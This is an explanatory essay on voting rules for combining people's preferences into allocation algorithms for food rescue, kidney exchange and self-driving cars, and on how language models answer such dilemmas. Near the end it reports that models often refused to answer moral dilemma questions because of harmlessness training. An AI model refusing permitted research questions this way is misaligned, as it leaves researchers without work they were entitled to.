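*The End Justifies the Mean* proposes a different average, the *angular mean*, which is the arrow that minimises the sum of the squared angles between itself and each person's arrow. If there are two groups and the minority makes up 30 per cent of people, the angular mean lies 30 per cent of the way from the majority's arrow to the minority's. If the two arrows are 150 degrees apart, the minority wins 30 per cent of disputes instead of 13 per cent.

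The paper proves a more general result under the same assumption about directions. In the long run, if a given share of voters have the same weight vector, they will agree with the rule on at least that share of all comparisons. This guarantee counts comparisons that nobody disputes. Two groups whose weight vectors are 120 degrees apart agree on a third of comparisons, so a 30 per cent minority could lose every dispute and the guarantee would still hold.

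The paper tested several rules on models of 137 countries from Moral Machine, 404 people who judged kidney patients, and 19 of the food prototype's participants. It then repeated the test using only the two features in each dataset that divided people most. The table shows the paper's scores converted into the share of comparisons on which the worst-served voter agrees with the combined ranking.

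| | Ordinary average | Angular mean | Borda count | Proportional Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine, all features | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Moral Machine, two features | 0.3% | 1.4% | 3% | 22% |
| Kidneys, all features | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Kidneys, two features | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 19% |
| Food, all features | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Food, two features | 10% | 15% | 9% | 30% |

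With all the features included, the choice of rule hardly matters, because the voters' weights are fairly similar. This supports averaging, but the 81 per cent figure overstates the support for the vehicle prototype, because each Moral Machine voter in this test is a country, and the test therefore doesn't capture disagreements between people in the same country.

With two features, the angular mean meets the paper's standard and the ordinary average fails it on the Moral Machine and kidney data. The standard is low, though, because it entitles each of 137 equal voters to agreement on only 0.7 per cent of comparisons. People in a country that agreed with the result on 1.4 per cent of comparisons would hardly feel represented. The theorem also provides no extra guarantee for a large group whose members have similar but not identical weights.

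*Proportional Sequential Borda* does much better. It ranks the Borda winner first, reduces the influence of the voters who contributed most to that win, and repeats the process for each lower place. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (2025) proves a guarantee for any group of voters, whether or not their rankings are identical. On average, the group's members agree with a share of the final ranking's comparisons that is at least roughly a quarter of the group's share of voters, so a group with 30 per cent of voters is guaranteed about 7.5 per cent of the comparisons. But the computer has to hold a new vote for every list of alternatives, and no single set of weights explains the results.

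No fixed weights can divide the wins between two conflicting yes-or-no features. For the groups of 60 and 40 volunteers at the start of this section, the angular mean gives weights of about 0.81 and 0.59, so the nearby charity still wins every time.

### Taking turns

Even in these conflicts, a rule that keeps track of past decisions can give each side some of the decisions. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) studied several such rules in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*. One of them, *Sequential Phragmén*, adapts a method that Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing members of the Swedish parliament.

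Under this rule, the winning alternative's supporters share a fixed number of points, which count against them in later decisions. The winner is the alternative whose supporters would have the lowest average total after the current decision's points are added. If each decision carries 120 points, the 60 volunteers who want short trips get 2 points each when they win, and the 40 who want to help poor areas get 3.

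| Donation | Total paid per person if the nearby charity wins | Total paid per person if the poorer area wins | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Nearby charity |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Poorer area |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | Nearby charity |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | Tie, broken here for the nearby charity |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | Poorer area |

After five donations, everyone has spent 6 points. The larger group has won three decisions and the smaller group two, in proportion to their sizes. Nobody has to define the groups in advance, because the calculation uses only each voter's list of acceptable alternatives.

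Chandak and colleagues prove that if 40 per cent of voters can agree on an acceptable alternative in every decision, at least one of them will approve of the winner in at least 40 per cent of decisions, rounded down to a whole number. If they agree in only half of the decisions, the guarantee shrinks to 20 per cent. Another rule, Proportional Approval Voting, offers a stronger guarantee, but it requires every decision to be known in advance, and a food charity doesn't know what donors will offer tomorrow.

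The researchers tested these rules on Moral Machine data. They fitted a separate model for each of 197 countries and a combined model to 100 answers from each country. They created 100 decisions with 100 alternatives each, and each country's model approved only its favourite. The combined model made the same choice as a simple count of approvals in 84 per cent of decisions. Five rules designed to share out decisions made satisfaction much more equal among countries and raised it for the least satisfied quarter.

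This suggests that training one model on everyone's answers doesn't blend their views in proportion, even when each country supplies the same number of answers. But Chandak and colleagues deliberately used alternatives that the countries' models ranked very differently. On randomly chosen alternatives, the models' rankings were mostly similar. A real crash would also involve far fewer than 100 options. The researchers say their results don't show that such models are ready for use.

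Sharing decisions among groups need not make people much less satisfied overall. When the same researchers applied the rules to ballots from elections in California and Colorado, Proportional Approval Voting spread satisfaction more evenly among voters than choosing the most popular option each time did, and average satisfaction hardly fell.

These rules don't eliminate strategic answering because, as Chandak and colleagues explain, no proportional rule of this kind can make honesty the best policy in every case. A group can withhold approval from an alternative it expects to win anyway and save its points for later, much as a charity under Australia's Balanced Like mechanism can gain by pretending not to want an item. Such strategies are harder to use when stored models cast the votes, because a person can't change her approvals from one donation to the next. Lee and colleagues' argument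 about unpredictable decisions is more convincing in that setting.

Approvals also don't show how much a decision matters to someone. *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (2026) develops proportional rules for voters who score every option, which would let a minority show which decisions it cares about most. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows how designers who have only pairwise comparisons, and don't know how large the groups are, can work out which group sizes are consistent with the answers and use them to make a model's behaviour more proportional. The method is meant for language models, but the kidney prototype's pooled answers have a similar form.

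### Does this suit food, kidneys and cars?

Taking turns suits food fairly well because 412 Food Rescue places many similar donations, and a charity that misses one can receive the next. The volunteer who lost trust in the staff because they gave little weight to poverty could have her view prevail in some decisions. But these rules give each opinion its share of decisions and don't guarantee each charity its share of food. If most voters, including most of the minority, overlook the same small shelter, it could receive nothing even under a perfectly proportional rule. The food prototype reduces this risk by including recent donations among its features.

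Kidneys are different because a patient who loses one tie may not get another chance. The kidney survey's scores favour a 30-year-old heavy drinker over a 70-year-old who rarely drank by about 60 to 40. With one fixed score per patient, the younger patient wins every direct tie. Under Sequential Phragmén, the older patient would win two ties in five, which is fairer to the people who answered the survey.

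Letting the minority decide the second tie isn't obviously fairer to the patients. A 70-year-old in the first tie would lose and a medically identical one in the second would win, only because the majority had won the first. The first patient gains nothing from the second one's transplant and may die before her turn comes.

Drawing a random respondent's model for each tie would give every such 70-year-old a 40 per cent chance. The minority view would prevail just as often on average, but patients with the same claim would face the same odds. A patient who stayed in the pool would also have a new chance in each tie, instead of losing every time because of the same score. Someone who thinks both patients have equal claims would still prefer an equal-chance lottery, because a patient's chances would then not depend on how popular her age and habits are.

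Long-run agreement is also a poor measure for a waiting list, because the angular mean's guarantee counts every comparison equally, while a donated lung goes to the first patient whose doctors accept it. Placing the 30th and 31st patients in the order a minority prefers does little for the patients that minority wanted to put first.

People in a crash may not get a second chance either, and taking turns would require the whole fleet to share a record of past crashes. Two identical emergencies could then end differently because of an unrelated crash in another city. Fixed weights would treat them alike and let everyone know the rule in advance. But if two outcomes differ only in whether the victim is a passenger or a pedestrian, fixed weights will favour the same side every time. A lottery could share the risk between passengers and pedestrians without a record of earlier crashes.

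## Whose preferences should count, and can a language model supply them?

Even the fairest voting rule gives influence only to the people who get a vote. Most of the people the prototypes' decisions would affect didn't get one, and there is no neutral way to decide who should. Language models may help predict how a particular person would answer, but they don't solve this problem, and their own answers differ most from people's in the cases where people disagree with each other.

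### Who answered and who bears the result

| Prototype | Whose preferences the researchers collected | Who would bear the result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Visitors to a website | Passengers, pedestrians and other road users |
| Kidneys | Paid online workers | Patients and their donors |
| Food | Charity staff, volunteers, food donors and recipient organisations | The people who eat the food |

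The gap between those who voted and those affected is widest for food, because the people who eat the donated food had no vote. Nearly everyone uses roads, so the main problem with the website's visitors is that they were an unrepresentative sample of road users. Any of the online workers could need a kidney one day.

Lee and colleagues gave several reasons for leaving out the charities' clients. The questions were about how the service runs, and earlier interviews had suggested that clients generally know nothing about the service because charities don't display where their food comes from. 412 Food Rescue also had no contact details for clients, for privacy reasons. The researchers instead relied on the recipient organisations' staff to speak for clients.

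These reasons are understandable but not fully convincing. Food donors also see little of the process after a driver leaves, yet they got 11 of the 100 votes. Clients know things that a dispatcher may not, such as whether they can reach a pantry during its opening hours or cook what it gives them. A charity could have handed out invitations with the food, without giving the researchers anyone's details.

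Lee and colleagues planned to include clients in their next version through an educational component and more targeted recruitment, including among minorities. They also considered an open system in which people could join or update their models at any time. They admitted that a tool alone wouldn't be enough, since some clients have no regular access to email or a phone. They don't seem to have published such a version.

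### The choice that comes before the vote

Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who designs a system to follow society's views must decide whose views to include (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*) and how to combine them (*aggregation*). A vote can't settle these questions on its own, because somebody must first decide who votes and how. For example, women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

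The choice of whose preferences to count can change a result without anyone noticing. If an autonomous car learns how fast to drive from its passengers, the people who breathe its pollution have no influence. Baum cites a study in which the energy efficiency of autonomous vehicles varied by 13 per cent depending on how they were programmed to drive. A survey of adults also excludes children, even though they cross streets and about a quarter of the world's population is under 15.

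The way preferences are measured isn't neutral either. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would go fast, while a car that learned from her answers about how she should drive would save energy, and either could be seen as following her real view. Some people, such as future generations, can't answer at all, so others have to answer for them, which Baum calls measurement by proxy. Lee and colleagues used it when they let eight representatives of recipient organisations, one of whom worked at an animal shelter, stand in for clients.

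Baum considers three reasons for following society's views: people should have a say in decisions that affect them, some designers would rather not make ethical choices themselves, and a crowd may find better answers than an individual. The second reason fails because choosing whose views to count is itself an ethical choice. Baum thinks the need to make this choice also severely limits the first reason, but that seems too strong. A designer who decides to ask the patients in a kidney exchange has made a moral choice, but still imposes much less on them than one who writes the priorities alone.

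Whoever decides whose preferences count can also steer the outcome. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers how people might do this deliberately, in the extreme case by changing the population through fertility policy or genocide. But some manipulation may be good, such as recruiting pantry clients to take part. Designers therefore need an ethical standard for telling good changes from bad ones before they count any votes.

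### Everyone the decision affects

If people should have a say in what affects them, the electorate for a kidney exchange is very large. It includes patients, donors, their families and perhaps everyone who may need a kidney one day.

Nobody can survey every stakeholder, but a good sample may be enough. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest choosing a representative group, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. Stakeholders could also elect representatives or pass their vote to someone they trust, and dedicated representatives could speak for small children and animals. Freedman led the kidney study, and the paper lists both the kidney and the vehicle prototypes among projects that recruited participants by convenient methods. It calls for more thought about recruitment.

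People affected by an allocation rule have a personal stake in it. A 70-year-old kidney patient, for example, has a reason to oppose a rule that favours the young. Designers could ask the general public instead, since most people don't know whether they will need a kidney at 30, at 70 or never. These respondents would be more impartial but less informed, because few of them know what dialysis is like.

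These decisions also affect some people much more than others. A client can go without dinner when a delivery is missed, while a longer trip takes ten more minutes of a volunteer's time. If votes had been weighted by what people stood to lose, clients would probably have had the largest share in the food prototype.

### More weight for those who know more

Lee and colleagues' participants chose a different basis, giving the staff 46 of the 100 votes largely because the staff know the whole service. Democratic elections count every ballot equally, but Conitzer and colleagues suggest that an AI developer might reasonably give more weight to experienced evaluators, or treat people who have influenced one another as less than fully independent.

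Experience helps with facts. A dispatcher knows how hard it is to find a driver for a 40-minute trip, and a surgeon knows how well a 70-year-old is likely to do with a new kidney. It is much less clear that either is better than other people at judging how much a poor household's meal should count against a volunteer's time, or an old patient's life against a young one's. This suggests letting experts supply the facts and a wider group decide how much each consideration should count.

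Answers to pairwise comparisons mix people's values with their forecasts. A dispatcher may choose the nearer charity because she expects nobody to drive to the other one. Designers could separate the two by showing every respondent the estimated chance that a volunteer will accept each trip.

Staff also have their own interests, since short trips make their work easier. A better argument for giving them extra votes is that they have to run the system and can ignore a rule they find unworkable, but this argument rests on their power rather than their knowledge. No client took part, so the people who already had votes decided how much each vote would count.

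### Removing some preferences beforehand

Lee and colleagues warn that opening an algorithm to the public may bring in opinions that are not socially acceptable. They suggest using *public reason* to limit participation, so that universally agreed principles can justify what the algorithm does. They don't specify who would set the limits.

Baum discusses excluding some people's preferences, such as those of serial killers, much as some democracies bar convicted felons from voting. But ideas about who is mad or unfit have changed greatly over time, so today's exclusions may later seem as wrong as past ones do now.

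It is safer to exclude a feature than to exclude a respondent. If a kidney exchange drops gender from its patient descriptions, a prejudiced respondent's views on the other features still count. The kidney and food researchers both screened features before asking people to make comparisons, and German law does something similar for cars.

A principle can rule out some preferences without ranking the rest. For example, people can agree that gender shouldn't affect who gets a kidney and still disagree about age. So designers who use principles to exclude some preferences can't necessarily use those principles to make the whole decision.

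Filters can also be abused. Researchers sometimes want to correct people's answers for inconsistency or bias to reach those people's "true" values. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether such values exist, and whether someone could use these corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. Designers could reduce this risk by publishing any filter before they collect answers, then showing how the result would differ without it.

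### When people reject all the options

A vote doesn't help people whose views don't fit the questions. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) examines how San Francisco assigned children to public schools. From 2011, families could rank any number of schools, including all 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm satisfied their preferences as far as places allowed. In 2018 the school board voted to redesign the system because many families were unhappy and the schools were still segregated by race and income.

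The rankings left out much of what families needed. A parent without a car could put a distant school first but couldn't ask for a bus route. An advisory council of African American parents wanted good programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, so that children wouldn't have to leave their neighbourhood for a good education. No ranking of the existing schools could express this. Even if every child had got into their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated.

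The prototypes restrict people in the same way. A pantry client might care most about deliveries that arrive on the same day each week, a patient might want hospitals to find more donors, and a pedestrian might want slower cars. They could not express these preferences by choosing between two charities, two patients or two crashes.

The comparison is limited because parents ranked schools for their own children, while most people in the prototypes' surveys judged what should happen to others. Robertson and Salehi also see a place for combining preferences, and they cite the food prototype to support the view that doing so can build trust when stakeholders have relatively equal power and resources. The people who took part may meet that condition, but a dispatcher and a family that depends on the food hardly do.

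Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families weigh features such as distance or language programmes, comment on the algorithm's settings and discuss both with one another. In 2014 a doctoral student used simulations to show San Francisco's policymakers that a proposal to give local children higher priority than those from underserved neighbourhoods would make access less equal, and the policymakers rejected it.

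### Can a fair procedure justify the result?

The majority can be wrong even if everyone takes part and likes the options. For example, most stakeholders might want a pantry that serves immigrants to be last in line for donated food, and their number wouldn't make that right.

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum (a different Baum) and Slavkovik distinguish *moral aggregation*, which combines moral values and allows for uncertainty, from *social aggregation*, which deals with differing values within a group. A vote among stakeholders is social aggregation, so it doesn't show whether they have weighed the moral considerations correctly.

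Supporters can reply that they are looking for legitimacy, not moral truth. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend, as a search for fair principles for including the different values people actually hold. Lee and colleagues call a policy legitimate when the people it governs have good reason to support it. People can have good reason to support a policy they think is mistaken, as voters do when their party loses a fair election.

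This reply works only where agreed principles don't already settle the matter. A principle against discrimination settles the case of the immigrants' pantry, so a vote adds nothing there. But no comparable principle determines whether a poorer neighbourhood is worth 10 or 15 extra minutes of driving. If the charity must choose and its stakeholders still disagree, a fair vote gives the losers a reason to go along with the result.

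They have that reason only if they had a real chance to influence the vote and can try to change the result later. The prototypes are weak on both counts, because pantry clients had no influence and a stored model keeps voting the old way after its owner changes her mind, unless someone updates it. Robertson and Salehi similarly call San Francisco's system a "facade of democracy" because families could submit rankings but could do little to challenge the algorithm.

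The argument doesn't support preference models in particular either, because a parliament, a lottery or a committee that consults patients can also be a fair procedure. Germany's parliament has a much better claim to speak for German road users than the visitors to a website do.

Conitzer and colleagues' strongest argument for explicit voting methods is that someone will combine people's views anyway. Developers who train one language model on many people's judgements already do so, often in a way that is hard to see or badly flawed. A dispatcher who guesses what volunteers want is also combining views. People can at least examine an explicit rule and object to it. The group also expects wider input to make systems fairer, improve their answers to factual questions and win more support, though it doesn't test these predictions.

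### What institutions do in practice

*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 AI projects that involved the public or other stakeholders, including Moral Machine and the food prototype. The projects most often recruited people who would use the system or supply its data and less often the people it would make decisions about. Some projects left groups out because those groups were hard to engage or only indirectly connected to the system.

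Kim and colleagues also interviewed five researchers. One regretted leaving out a group whose inclusion could have added years to the study, and thought that even a small, biased sample of that group would have been better than none. Three said that nonprofits were no longer using the algorithms the researchers had built. The reasons they gave included researchers moving to other universities and a nonprofit changing how it collected data. Partners sometimes benefited in other ways, such as funding or better records.

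Taking part can also change what people want. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) describes a project on allocating resources in which a participant might start out wanting resources nearby, then begin to consider poverty and income while answering comparison questions. By the end, many had very different priorities, which a single survey would have missed. It would also have missed that the people available to take part kept changing, and that the definition of the best algorithm changed with them.

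Governments have tried other forms of participation. Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, give several examples:

- Barcelona runs an online platform where residents can influence urban planning.
- Amsterdam has a purchasing strategy under which companies that sell AI to the city must show how they will involve residents. The city is still working out how to judge whether they do.
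- At least 20 jurisdictions in the United States had passed laws by 2021 that give the public some oversight of police surveillance technology, which has slowed purchases.

None of these examples turns residents' answers into an algorithm's weights. Saxena and colleagues find limited evidence that participation leads to more responsible AI, and warn of "pseudo-participation". Boston documented the changes it made to project plans because of public input. An organ network could likewise document how public input changed its weights, which would be a more revealing check than counting the people who attended a meeting.

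### How language models answer kidney dilemmas

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so a designer might instead ask a language model how they would answer. Dickerson and colleagues compared the answers of nine models with those people had given in earlier kidney surveys: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. These models all date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may answer differently.

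The models did well on easy questions. Every model had the same top two and bottom two as people among the eight patient profiles from Freedman and colleagues' survey. But many put drinking ahead of age, while people did the opposite, and some models followed a single feature. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People sometimes chose an older patient or a heavier drinker.

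On several questions that had divided people, most of the models chose a different patient than the majority of people did. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and to working hours after the transplant, and less weight to time spent waiting.

Each model's answers also varied far less than people's. On one set of 14 questions, 17 per cent of people's answers went against the majority. When the researchers asked the models the same questions 60 times, only 0.2 to 6 per cent of a model's answers differed from its usual choice. The models seldom chose to toss a coin, and rewording that option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference. Polling a thousand copies of one model would therefore capture much less disagreement than polling the public.

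Dickerson and colleagues then *fine-tuned* four smaller models, which means training them further on examples. They used a survey in which 132 people had each answered 40 questions. The models learned from each person's first 30 answers, 3,960 in all, and predicted the other ten. The table shows how many predictions were correct, alongside results for two simpler programs trained only on the survey.

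| | Two patients: before | Two patients: after | With a coin toss: before | With a coin toss: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |
| Simple neural network | – | 77% | – | 67% |

This is a large improvement from fairly little data. But the simpler programs did about as well as the best language model, so whatever the language models had already learned about human values gave them no clear advantage here.

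Fine-tuning also led the models to choose the coin toss, but often not when the person did. More than 60 per cent of their coin tosses came on questions where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had chosen the coin toss.

### Comparisons with Moral Machine

Larger models come closer to Moral Machine's human averages, but only slowly. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* compared 75 model versions, including some from the Llama, DeepSeek, GPT, Claude, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. When a model was ten times as large, its distance from the averages was typically about 21 per cent smaller. At that rate, halving the distance would require a model about 1,000 times as large. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially among the smaller ones.

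A model can match a population's average preferences without answering as any individual would. Suppose three-quarters of people would always save the young group and the rest would always save the old one. A model that saved the young in three-quarters of dilemmas would match the average exactly, even though every person in the population chooses the same group each time.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports a more basic problem. Models often refused to answer the dilemmas because their developers had trained them to avoid harmful content. The paper notes that such training has already influenced commercial models such as GPT-4o. A designer who consults one therefore also gives its developer a say, which wouldn't show up in any count of the votes.

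### Predicting a person or replacing a public

The food prototype's models each predicted one known person, and participants who stayed to the end could check their model and reject it.

Language models could make this kind of participation easier. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people could give their views in their own words and a language model could turn them into a ranking. A pantry client with ten minutes might find this easier than making 40 comparisons, though she would need a chance to correct the result. Having a model guess her views from a handful of answers would be riskier. When Dickerson and colleagues gave language models a few examples of a person's choices, the models failed to recover that person's preferences.

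Conitzer and colleagues also describe a more ambitious design. A model would learn how people's answers relate to their recorded characteristics, then simulate the votes of a representative population, including people who were never surveyed. They expect this to work only if the unsurveyed people resemble those in the training data. It would therefore be least reliable for groups that researchers have never surveyed, such as the clients the food prototype left out.

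More data could improve such predictions, but whether that would be enough depends on why the designers wanted people's views. If they only want good answers, the source doesn't matter in principle, and an accurate enough model might do. But if they want to give people a say, even a perfect prediction isn't enough, because a simulated pantry client can't object to the list of features or change her mind after talking to a driver.
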